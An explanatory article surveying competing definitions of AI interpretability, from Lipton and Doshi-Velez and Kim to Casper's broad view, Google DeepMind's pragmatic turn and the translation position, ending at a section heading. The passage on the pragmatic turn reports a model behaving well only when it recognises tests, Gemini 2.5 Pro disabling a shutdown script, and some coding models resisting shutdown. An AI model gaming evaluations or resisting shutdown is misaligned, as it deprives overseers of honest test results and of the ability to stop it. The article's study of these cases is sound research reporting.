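# Definitions of interpretability in AI: translation into human concepts, or any method that predicts what a system will do

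## What the word "interpretability" has been used to mean

In artificial intelligence, interpretability is the study of how people can understand what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Training sets the model's parameters from data, rather than programmers writing them line by line the way they write ordinary software, so the people who trained the model may know little about it beyond how well it scores on a test.

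Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the word "interpretability." Some use it only for translating what a model represents into human concepts. Others use it for any method that helps someone predict or describe a system better, including reasoning from flaws in its training data. Both ideas were in print by 2017.

### What a trained model consists of

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a simple model trained on records of the hourly rainfall at a beach. The model multiplies each measured quantity by a number, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a fixed function. Training sets these numbers, called weights, to fit the records, so that y = f(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ) becomes, say, y = f(5x₁ + … + 9xₙ). Given new measurements,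 the trained model makes a prediction about the rain.

A neural network chains many such formulas together. Each layer takes the numbers the previous layer produced, multiplies them by its own weights and passes the results on, until the last layer gives the output. A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The network's behaviour is the pattern of outputs it gives across inputs, and anyone with access to the running system can observe it without looking inside.

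Training data can shape a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than patients without it. In the training data, fewer asthmatic patients had died because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatic patients would have received less of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

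An expert can learn something by reading the weights of a formula as small as the rainfall model. Broniatowski imagines a meteorologist who examines the weights and recognises an incoming cold front. But a single weight means little on its own. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

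In a large network, most weights multiply unlabelled activations from earlier layers rather than named quantities such as air pressure. Each activation's effect on the output depends on the values of many others. Someone with all the weights could in principle work through the arithmetic for one input by hand, but this would only produce the same output as running the model, and it would not help them predict the output for the next input.

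Trying every input to see what a model will do is also impractical. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of black-and-white images 10 pixels wide and 10 high. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such images, or about 10³⁰, and a complete table of a model's responses would need a row for each. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says firms keep AI systems out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because they cannot fully set the limits on what the systems will do. In mortgage lending, he adds, the law requires that decisions be explainable, so opacity alone can rule a model out.

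### Lipton's division: transparency and after-the-fact explanation

By 2016 many researchers claimed that their models were interpretable, but few said what they meant by it. Lipton reasoned that either everyone shared a definition that nobody had managed to write down, or the term had no settled meaning and claims made with it only looked scientific. His reading of the literature suggested the second, and he sorted the different ideas that people had used the term for.

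Lipton sorted the properties of interpretable models into two categories. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation (explanation after the fact) concerns "what else can the model tell me?" He called this division useful but not absolute. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) restates it as one between how a model functions internally and how it behaves.

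Lipton writes that transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to the procedure that trained it. A model has what he calls simulatability if a person could take the input and all the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A small decision tree or a short set of rules meets this standard. *How transparency changed over time*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the models used before the rise of machine learning as interpretable in this sense, since a person could run them mentally and predict what they would do with new inputs. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton observes that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later authors used the term more loosely, and it now commonly means how well a person, or a stand-in for one,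 can predict a model's outputs from an explanation of it.

Lipton uses "decomposability" to mean transparency of a model's parts, which requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. For example, one node of a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

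Post-hoc explanation requires none of this. A second model may generate a sentence to accompany a prediction. A saliency map may highlight the parts of an image that would most change the output if altered. A diagnostic system may justify calling a tumour malignant by showing other tumours that resemble it in the model's internal representation. Lipton notes that people are interpretable only in this sense, since they may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. He infers that one purpose of an interpretation may be "to convey useful information of any kind", an early and very broad account of what the word could include.

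### Two definitions: predictable results and understandable terms

In the same year, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They were writing about an algorithm they had built to summarise large datasets, not about the inside of a neural network. The algorithm picks out typical examples, called prototypes, and examples that the prototypes fail to represent, called criticisms. They wanted to help users "construct better mental models" of complicated data.

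A pilot experiment used this definition. Participants had to assign a new image to one of two groups, using either all the images in each group, the prototypes alone, the prototypes and the criticisms, or a small random sample. The researchers measured "correctly" by accuracy and "efficiently" by minutes per question. Only three people took part, answering 21 questions each, so the experiment is interesting for how it turned a definition into a measurement, not for its result.

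Many readers know the definition in a slightly different form. *Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook, credits the same paper with defining interpretability as "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". This paraphrase turns a yes-or-no condition into a matter of degree, drops the requirement of speed and applies to models rather than methods in general. Molnar also gives a definition from Tim Miller that he says he likes, the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. The two definitions can disagree, since a commuter may predict to the minute when a set of traffic lights will change without knowing what makes them change.

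Been Kim also co-wrote the best-known definition based on understanding, published a year later. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) started from the dictionary and defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive and complained that the field was relying on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it".

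Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability when they cannot fully specify the problem a system is meant to solve. For a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which the system may fail. A lender may want to avoid discrimination without being able to reduce fairness to a formula. In such cases, an explanation lets a person check the system's reasoning against standards that test scores don't measure. They thought explanation was unnecessary when errors have slight consequences or long use has made a system trustworthy, and gave sorting mail by postal code as an example.

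In 2016, Kim and her co-authors defined interpretability as successful prediction. "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning", which Doshi-Velez and Kim published in 2017, instead treats prediction as one of several ways to test for understanding. It proposes three levels of evaluation: experts doing a real task with the help of an explanation, lay people doing a simplified task, and formal proxies, such as a model's sparsity, that involve no people. One simplified task is forward simulation, in which participants receive an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, counterfactual simulation, participants must say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

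Later work has used both definitions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) returns to the one based on prediction, under which people understand a model's rules if they can apply them to predict its output correctly. It measures an explanation's usefulness by training participants on a set of examples, testing how accurately they then predict the model's output, and comparing their accuracy with a baseline. The paper also distinguishes an explanation's understandability from its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computes. A simplified explanation may be easy to understand but misleading.

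Barbiero and colleagues ask for both prediction and shared concepts, and they state the prediction requirement more exactly than the earlier papers had. Take an input x. One route runs the model on x and translates its output into the user's terms. The other translates x into the user's terms and lets the user's own mental model produce an answer. Writing f for the model, h for the mental model and τ for the translations, the user can predict the model if

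τ_Y(f(x)) = h(τ_X(x)) for every input x.

Barbiero and colleagues call this condition "essential (but not enough)". They add that the variables in an interpretable model should mean the same thing as the user's concepts, so that "red" in the model matches "red" for the user. They also require the model to discard irrelevant detail and to belong to a class of models the user can reason about, such as linear models for someone who reasons only in linear terms.

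### Interpretability and explainability

Authors also disagree about how "interpretable" relates to "explainable". Molnar uses the terms interchangeably, and Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability partly as an ability to explain. Other authors distinguish the terms, but in different ways. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) finds three positions in the literature. The first is that interpretability is a precondition of explainability, because the outputs of a model with transparent workings can be explained by default. The second reverses the dependence, holding that explainable models are interpretable but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. The remaining authors treat the words as synonyms.

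Cynthia Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, calls a model interpretable if its builders constrained its form from the start so that it is useful to someone or respects known structure in its field. She uses "explanation" to mean building a second model afterwards to account for a black box.

Broniatowski uses psychology to distinguish explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and is mostly useful to technical staff who want to repair or improve the system. An interpretation is what the output means for a user's decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic.

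NIST adopted much the same distinction in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The chapter defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". According to NIST, transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST is now revising the framework.

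Much current research uses "interpretability" differently. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, which NIST would classify as explainability. An auditor who works from the NIST text and a researcher who studies activations may therefore both promise "interpretability" and deliver different things.

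### The questions in dispute

Part of the disagreement is only about labels, and an author can remove it by defining the term. Three questions are about more than labels, because their answers determine which methods count as interpretability and what a researcher must show to claim success.

Writers differ on how broad the term should be. Lipton's phrase "useful information of any kind" already suggested a very wide reading. Stephen Casper, in *EIS II* (2023), a post in a series on interpretability for engineers, tentatively proposed a definition that includes any method of better predicting or describing something new about a system. Measuring a model's accuracy on a test set counts as interpretability under a definition that wide. Narrower definitions include only methods that examine the model's internal computations, or only those that leave a person better informed.

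Definitions also differ on whether interpretability requires human concepts. Doshi-Velez and Kim's phrase "understandable terms" suggests that it does, and Barbiero and colleagues make the requirement explicit. The 2016 prediction definition mentions a user but no concepts, and a user might learn to predict a model using quantities that no human language has a word for. *AI interpretability*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, does not even require a human, since it refers to understanding by "humans or other outside observers".

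The last concerns the training data. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients could have guessed the model's error from the records, without running the model or inspecting its weights. Casper counts inferring a probable bias in the model from a bias in the dataset as the same sort of insight as a finding about the network's internal circuits. *What is interpretability*, another Alignment Forum post, includes methods that trace a particular decision back to the training examples that influenced it, but those methods need the trained model as well as the data. Whether the doctor's guess counts as an interpretation of the model, or only of the records, depends on the definition.

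## The broad position: any method that predicts or describes something new

Stephen Casper arrived at a broad definition of interpretability by asking what use the term has for engineers. In *EIS II*, he judges every way of studying a model by whether it helps them build, repair and deploy models. By this standard, he finds no good reason to separate what researchers usually call interpretability from ordinary testing or from examining the training data.

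### Alice, Bob and the gorilla label

Casper begins with a parable about two researchers who want to fix a real failure. In 2015, a Black software developer complained publicly that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, finds neurons and weights that seem to process the faces and bodies of humans and gorillas. She publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. Another researcher then edits the model in a way that should solve the problem if Alice is right, but the edited model classifies many gorillas as humans.

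Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training data, notices that few Black people appear in it, and suggests making the data more representative and retraining the model. This mostly fixes the mistake and has no side effects.

Casper concludes that understanding a model's mechanism may not be the best way to get it working, and that researchers shouldn't favour a method because it is cleverer or easier to publish. But he also writes that some problems may need complicated methods, and that Alice's analysis might still lead to something useful later.

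Casper says that the shortage of Black people in the data was real, but Bob's successful retraining and the failure of Alice's hypothesis are invented. Google's actual response was cruder. After the 2015 incident, it blocked "gorilla" from searches and image tags, as a company spokesperson confirmed. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test on 40,000 images in which the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". The block was apparently still there five years later. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) relays a New York Times test on 44 images, in which the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas.

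One commenter under Casper's post pointed out the discrepancy. Google's fix is consistent with part of Casper's argument, since the company stopped the offensive label without needing to explain it. But the fix doesn't support the idea that Bob's remedy is easy. Google may have decided that even a tiny remaining risk was too great, but it would have had less reason to leave gorillas out of its product for eight years if better data could have mostly solved the problem.

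The parable compares two repairs as well as two diagnoses. Alice's colleague edits the weights, while Bob has the model retrained, which requires access to the data and money for another training run. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, note that retraining is expensive and may introduce new problems. They see targeted edits as a cheaper alternative that isn't yet fully practical. Someone who had read Alice's paper could also have decided to collect better data.

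### What the definition includes

In an earlier draft of his post, Casper defined "interpretability tool" very broadly as "any method by which something novel about a system can be better predicted or ...". He gives five examples of what a researcher might report about a model and treats them all as the same type of insight. One concerns an adversarial input, which someone has altered so that the model gets it wrong. The table shows how the researcher would know each thing and what it would suggest about behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

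| What the researcher reports | How the researcher knows | What it suggests about unobserved behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model handles 85% of the data correctly | Running it on test data | A similar error rate on similar data, but not which inputs will fail |
| An adversarial change to a particular input makes the model fail | Running it on the altered input | The same input will probably fail again, and others might |
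| Removing 90% of the weights lowers performance by only 2% | Removing the weights and testing again | The smaller model should do about as well on similar data |
| The dataset has a certain bias, so the model probably does too | Examining the data | The model will show the bias when someone tests it |
| A circuit of certain neurons and weights is responsible for a behaviour | Examining the model's internals | Changing the circuit should change the behaviour |

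In Casper's definition, "novel" describes the information the researcher learns, so the model doesn't have to do anything new. An accuracy of 85% counts, even though it summarises answers the model has already given, because nobody knew the figure before the test.

A stricter reading would require a method to predict behaviour not yet observed. Only the report about dataset bias is worded as such a prediction. The others become predictions when the researcher adds an assumption, such as that future inputs will resemble the test data. That assumption can fail badly. For example, the pneumonia model Lipton described would have looked accurate on further records from the same hospitals. Its builders would have learned something new about the model from the test score, but they would have been misled about asthmatic patients.

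The words "or described" widen the definition further. Suppose a researcher catalogues which neurons respond to which kinds of image but can't say what the model will do with any new image. The catalogue describes something new about the system, so the method that produced it qualifies. On the stricter reading, the method would qualify only once someone had used it to make a prediction and checked the result. The method would also not meet the prediction-based definition that Kim and her co-authors gave in 2016.

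"Better" is vague too. Almost any measurement qualifies if the word means better than knowing nothing, but many elaborate techniques may not qualify if it means better than the simplest alternative. Casper also doesn't specify who must find the description better. A complete list of a network's weights describes the network exactly, but a person can't use it.

In the post that quoted this definition, Casper still thought it was "ok" but no longer cared about any particular definition, so it would be unfair to criticize his wording too harshly. In a later podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that people, himself included, use "interpretability" and related terms to mean whatever they want.

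### Interchangeable means to an end

Casper cared more about the claim that interpretability tools are "entirely fungible", or interchangeable, with other techniques for describing, evaluating and debugging models. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because an engineer can't use a test score to find which part of a network to edit, or a circuit diagram to find how often the model is wrong.

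Casper's own remarks to Filan count against the literal version. He described interpretability as one of a small set of approaches that might expose especially well-hidden problems. His examples included Trojans, which are weaknesses an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. They appear only when an input contains a particular trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include. An engineer can't swap tools freely if only some of them can find such a problem.

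A weaker version of the claim, which is easier to defend, is that different tools often compete to do the same job, and an engineer should judge them all by how well they do it, whatever research community they come from. This version allows that one tool may be much better than the others for a given job. It is enough to support Casper's practical advice that researchers should not grade "different classes of solutions each on different curves".

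The interview also gives a good reason to count some techniques that people don't usually call interpretability. Casper said that finding a class of inputs that fools a network is "not unlike an interpretation", even if it isn't a very rich one. Filan brought up researchers who had trained a program to beat the strongest Go-playing models. The program was otherwise so weak that he thought a beginner could beat it after a day or two of lessons. But a decent player could study how it won and copy the strategy against the same models. Filan took this as a sign that the player had understood something about the losing model.

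Casper quotes Maya Krishnan, who made the argument about means and ends in 2020. She argued that people who complain that a model is a black box usually want something else, such as a fair or reliable system, and that an interpretation is only one way to get it. She wrote that they end up "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself" when they demand interpretability, and so overlook other solutions. She recommended stating the aim directly where possible.

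*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary of Krishnan's paper of the same name, describes two more of her arguments. Krishnan finds the usual definition, that a system is interpretable if people can understand it, unhelpful because it doesn't specify whether they should understand the prediction, the process that led to it or the justification for it. She adds that a causal account of a decision is not a justification. Someone who asks a person why she gave an answer doesn't want to hear which of her neurons fired, and tracing an input's path through a network may be just as unsatisfying. Krishnan does not go as far as saying that researchers should abandon the concept.

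Casper and Krishnan use the word "interpretability" differently but give similar advice, so an engineer could follow either without deciding who uses the word correctly. Krishnan takes Bob's look at the dataset to show that a bias problem can be solved without interpretability, while Casper thinks Bob's method is interpretability, or at least has as good a claim to the name as Alice's.

How far their argument applies depends on the goal. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) agrees that people seldom want interpretability for its own sake, but the goals it lists for interpretability include autonomy, procedural fairness and public accountability as well as safety and performance. Some of these goals can't be met any other way. A lender that rebalances its training data may treat future applicants more fairly, but it still hasn't told a rejected applicant why it turned her down. If she is entitled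 to a reason, the lender has to explain the decision. Krishnan's distinction between causes and justifications applies here too, since a list of weights wouldn't satisfy the applicant either.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, a leading group in the field, adopted much of this reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, using whatever methods solved them. The team was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own, but didn't rule out that such work might succeed with more time. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a way for his team to have more impact.

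The Google DeepMind team recommends choosing a long-term goal and then a "proxy task" on today's models that gives measurable feedback on progress towards it. Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers then used a concept vector, a direction in a model's activations that is taken to stand for a human concept. When they subtracted the vector for being evaluated from the activations, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard in such experiments to be sure that the behaviour changed because the model no longer recognised the test, and not because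 of a side effect of the intervention.

The team asks whether all this is really mechanistic interpretability, and answers that it is proposing something broader, that the question is the wrong one, and that "semantics are unimportant here". It still uses "interpretability" more narrowly than Casper did, only for work that aims to understand a model. Its own field includes any work that either has that aim or uses the model's internals. Reading a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something counts as interpretability, even though it doesn't use internals. Anthropic's experiment did use them but wasn't interpretability, since its main result was an application. Most ordinary machine learning does neither, so it falls outside the team's field. Casper's broad definition wouldn't exclude it, since even a test score satisfies that definition.

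The team used simple methods to investigate Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave the model a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had explained a behaviour and predicted how to stop it without examining the model's activations. The explanation doesn't extend to every model, since another research group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer instructions.

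By comparison, the team thinks it wasted much of 2024. It was working on sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, which the team hoped people could understand more easily. It tracked progress mainly by how accurately the features reproduced the original activations. The score improved, but the researchers couldn't tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more when they predicted that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, then tested it and found that it mostly didn't.

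For Google DeepMind, a proxy task can be a practical application or a prediction that would be false if the researcher had misunderstood the model. For example, if one direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. This view is close to the stricter reading of Casper's definition. The team welcomes descriptions at the start of a project but wants a successful prediction before trusting them.

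### If nearly everything counts

The broad definition may exclude too little to be useful. A commenter under *EIS II* asked for examples of alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) that wouldn't be interpretability research. The commenter was happy for Casper to use "interpretability" for any way of acquiring information about AI systems, if that was all he meant. The reply was that all but a few kinds of alignment research are interchangeable with interpretability, but that most work on "outer alignment" (giving a system an objective that matches what people want) is sufficiently different.

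The broad definition does exclude work that changes systems without finding out anything new about them. Someone who designs a better objective is deciding what a system should do, and needn't learn anything about a system that already exists. Google's block on "gorilla" arguably falls outside too, because the company changed what its product could display without finding out anything new about the model. But any way of learning about a system counts as interpretability, so a reader who hears that a company has "done interpretability" on a model can't tell whether it has traced a circuit or calculated an error rate.

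Casper and Google DeepMind would probably answer that nobody needs to learn this from the word "interpretability" alone, because researchers can say exactly what they did. That answer seems right within a team whose members all know which methods they are using. It works less well when people use the word to assess the record of a whole field.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, defends the field against the charge that it hasn't improved AI systems. He argues that major innovations have all come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. Much of that analysis was informal and relied on intuition, but he says it is "still interpretability work". He thinks sceptics who exclude this work, or the step from analysis to improvement, define the field too narrowly.

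Later in the same essay, Potts discusses a safety problem in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through what Potts calls "free-form analysis", and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or to particular activations. Potts therefore concludes that he still has no success story for interpretability in safety.

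Yet Potts counted informal analysis as interpretability when he credited the field with better models. Counting it here too would make the GPT-4o episode a success for interpretability, while excluding it would mean the field loses some of the improvements he credited to it. Potts specifies that he was looking for a contribution from "cutting-edge" interpretability, so he isn't strictly contradicting himself. But the verdict on the field changes with the definition, and people decide what to fund partly on such verdicts. Potts himself mentions that too narrow a definition can affect funding.

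### Gentler standards for young methods

Casper ended his post by asking for other cases in which people judge different techniques by different standards. A commenter suggested electric cars. Early ones were worse than petrol cars in everything but theoretical promise, people judged them by a separate standard, and now most people are impressed by them. The commenter suggested that early technologies may deserve gentle treatment, but admitted that a consumer market differs in important ways from a set of tools for engineers.

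The comparison is a reasonable argument for patience. Potts lists cases where interpretability research has already led to better models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found an image classifier that beat the best of its time by using a new method that attributes a network's outputs to parts of its input. Orgad and colleagues add that it is too early to dismiss such a young field, since the models it studies have existed in their current form for only about five years.

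A company can be patient in funding a technique that performs worse than its rivals today, as long as it knows how large the gap is and whether it is closing. Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve" for this reason. They want researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), not only with each other. They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which these simpler techniques often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

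Orgad and colleagues also show that someone can demand practical results without adopting a broad definition. They call work "interpretability-oriented" if it aims to explain or analyse a model, and "actionable" if its findings lead people to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, for purposes beyond interpretability. They rate how precisely researchers specify an action and how well they have tested it. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low on both. In one of their examples of useful work, researchers estimated which demonstrations had helped or harmed a robot's training, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

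Under this scheme, usefulness is a measure of how good interpretability research is, not part of its definition. An engineer can therefore accept nearly everything Casper recommends, including comparing Alice's method with Bob's on equal terms, and still say that a test score isn't an interpretation.

### Whether task results crowd out understanding

Some critics think the pragmatic approach gives researchers two competing goals. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, Yogesh describes judging research by whether it revealed something real about how a model works, and by whether it improved some chosen measure, such as how often the model deceives people. Google DeepMind's approach uses both tests, but Yogesh expects the second to take over, because an improved number is easier to recognise than an insight. Researchers who study internals would then have to do that extra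 work while competing with people who skip it. The surviving projects would be those that beat simple baselines, whether or not researchers learned anything from them.

His example is the natural language autoencoder, a model that Anthropic trained to translate activations into readable text and announced in May 2026. Anthropic's researchers warned that they couldn't tell which part of an activation had led to a given explanation, and that the model might describe structure that wasn't there. Yogesh concludes that the method doesn't provide understanding, and that it might also fail as a safety tool if people use it to monitor thoughts and some of the thoughts it describes aren't real. Even if some of its explanations are false, the method can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, as long as someone tests them by other means.

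Yogesh makes a prediction about incentives but gives no data on whether it has come true. Orgad and colleagues describe the opposite pressure, writing that journals and conferences accept interpretability papers for novelty alone, while reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. This evidence suggests that practical measures had not become dominant in the field by then, though it doesn't show what would happen if the whole field followed Google DeepMind.

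*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues for research that has no practical goal yet. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made the argument at a workshop in response to Google DeepMind's post. He compared pragmatic interpretability to the work of the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who around 1600 were making useful lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and impressed the Venetian senate by showing it distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because for the first time people have a second example of intelligence and can take it apart to ask what thinking is.

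A reader of Bau's post replied that Galileo was not acting out of idle curiosity, since he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The correction brings him a little closer to Google DeepMind, which also values curiosity but advises researchers to limit the time they spend exploring and then look for a task that tests what they have found. Bau and DeepMind still disagree about how soon a researcher should have to produce such a task. Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau, because they don't expect all work to be actionable immediately.

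Bau's kind of research fits the wording of Casper's definition, since a new description of how a model represents meaning qualifies. It fits less well with Casper's reason for offering the definition, which was that engineers should care about whatever helps them build better models. Casper told Filan that he would never call basic discoveries useless, but he emphasized them less because powerful systems might arrive soon, most interpretability research in AI safety was already of that kind, and applications give clearer signs of progress.

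Bau thinks the most important purpose of interpretability is to expand what people understand, including by teaching them things that AI systems have learned and no human knew. He says interpretability researchers try to improve human insight, while other machine-learning researchers try to make AI smarter. A method that predicted all of a model's mistakes without helping its users understand why the model makes them would fully satisfy Casper's definition, but it would do little for the purpose Bau considers most important.

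## The translation position: expressing a model in human concepts

The translation position holds that interpreting a model means expressing what it represents or computes in concepts that a person has or can learn. On this view, an interpretation is always meant for someone to understand, so a method that only predicts a model's mistakes doesn't interpret it.

Casper co-wrote *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works that defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in "human-understandable terms". In a 2023 draft, he gave a broader definition that covers anything new about the system, not just its computations, and no longer requires human terms. A test score of 85%, for example, is easy for anyone to understand but describes the model's results rather than its computations, so it fits the later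 definition much better than the earlier one.

In the comments under the first post of the series, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood objected that Casper used "interpretability" so broadly that he was confused about what counted. Greenblatt had just said that he wouldn't call another group's work interpretability, because it didn't directly aim at better human understanding of AI systems. He then clarified that he meant "someone (humans or AIs)" coming to understand better how an AI works. His definition requires that someone understand the system, but not that they understand it in human concepts, so it is similar to the translation definition but not the same.

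The philosopher David Chalmers states the definition more directly in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he describes interpretability as explaining what AI systems are doing "in terms a human can understand". He includes both mechanistic interpretability and behavioural interpretability, which analyses only inputs and outputs. The translation position therefore requires an explanation that humans can understand, but does not restrict the kind of evidence behind it.

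### Why a prediction may not be enough

Suppose a hospital uses a model to classify images of cells as cancerous or healthy, and a second program to predict, without giving reasons, which images the model will get wrong. The hospital benefits because it can send those images to a doctor. But nobody knows whether the second program will still work on images from a new laboratory. The hospital also can't repair the first model, because the list of images it is expected to misclassify doesn't show what they have in common.

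Suppose someone finds that the model is treating a bluish tint in some images as a sign of cancer. A doctor can object that the tint has nothing to do with the disease. Engineers can correct the colour, and the hospital can expect errors on images from any laboratory that produces the same tint. Knowing the concept lets people question the model, repair it and anticipate new failures, which is the best reason for wanting a translation as well as a prediction.

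The bluish tint is Been Kim's example, from the Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. She was responding in part to a remark by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that these networks are already very interpretable because anyone can read off the value at every node. Kim replied that humans communicate "with concepts". They describe a picture by saying that it shows a dog with puffy hair, rather than by listing the colour values of pixels 100 to 200.

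Kim doesn't ask for a complete translation. She distinguishes interpretability for science, which studies a network in full detail, from interpretability for responsible use, which needs only enough understanding to use a tool safely. She would rather cut down a tree with a chainsaw than a handsaw, although she doesn't fully understand chainsaws, because she can learn from the manual how to avoid cutting off her fingers. The manual is useful to her because its warnings use ideas she already has, such as cutting and fingers. Someone who holds the broad position could also claim this example, since a manual is mostly a set of predictions about what will go wrong.

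Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) give a more developed account in *What is Interpretability?*, which shares its title with the Alignment Forum post mentioned earlier. They argue that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. To explain one of its classifications, someone could list the numbers in the image, every weight in the network and the rule that the most probable category wins. The classification follows deductively from these, which satisfies a standard account of scientific explanation from the 1940s, on which general laws and particular facts together entail the event.

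Almost nobody could understand such an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable", and its product is another explanation. One way to interpret an explanation is to replace an unnamed variable with familiar words. If an investigator finds that the variable *v* measures radiologically white tissue and puts those words in its place, a radiologist can follow the new version. An investigator can also narrow the range of cases. A network that has learned to output the absolute value of any number, |x|, just returns x when the input is positive. A third way is to approximate the network with a smaller model, such as a short decision tree.

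This account also says what people are supposed to understand, namely an explanation, which answers part of Krishnan's complaint that the usual definition leaves this unclear. Krishnan may also be right that many problems have solutions that don't involve interpretability, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher reply that this is no reason to give up defining the term.

A drawback of this account is that understanding varies from person to person. An explanation that satisfies the engineer who built the network may mean nothing to the radiologist who uses it. Chalmers deals with this by using "explainability" for ordinary users and "interpretability" for theorists, who can follow technical terms. With or without this distinction, a researcher who claims to have interpreted a model should specify who can understand the interpretation.

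Simplifying an explanation can make it misleading, so the harder problem is deciding how the new explanation must relate to the old one. *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, a 2025 position paper, therefore requires a good explanation to be faithful to the model, understandable and well communicated. It argues that mechanistic interpretability researchers have focused on faithfulness and neglected the person receiving the explanation. Much of the technical work on translation tries to make explanations both faithful and understandable.

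### Beliefs and goals as well as concepts

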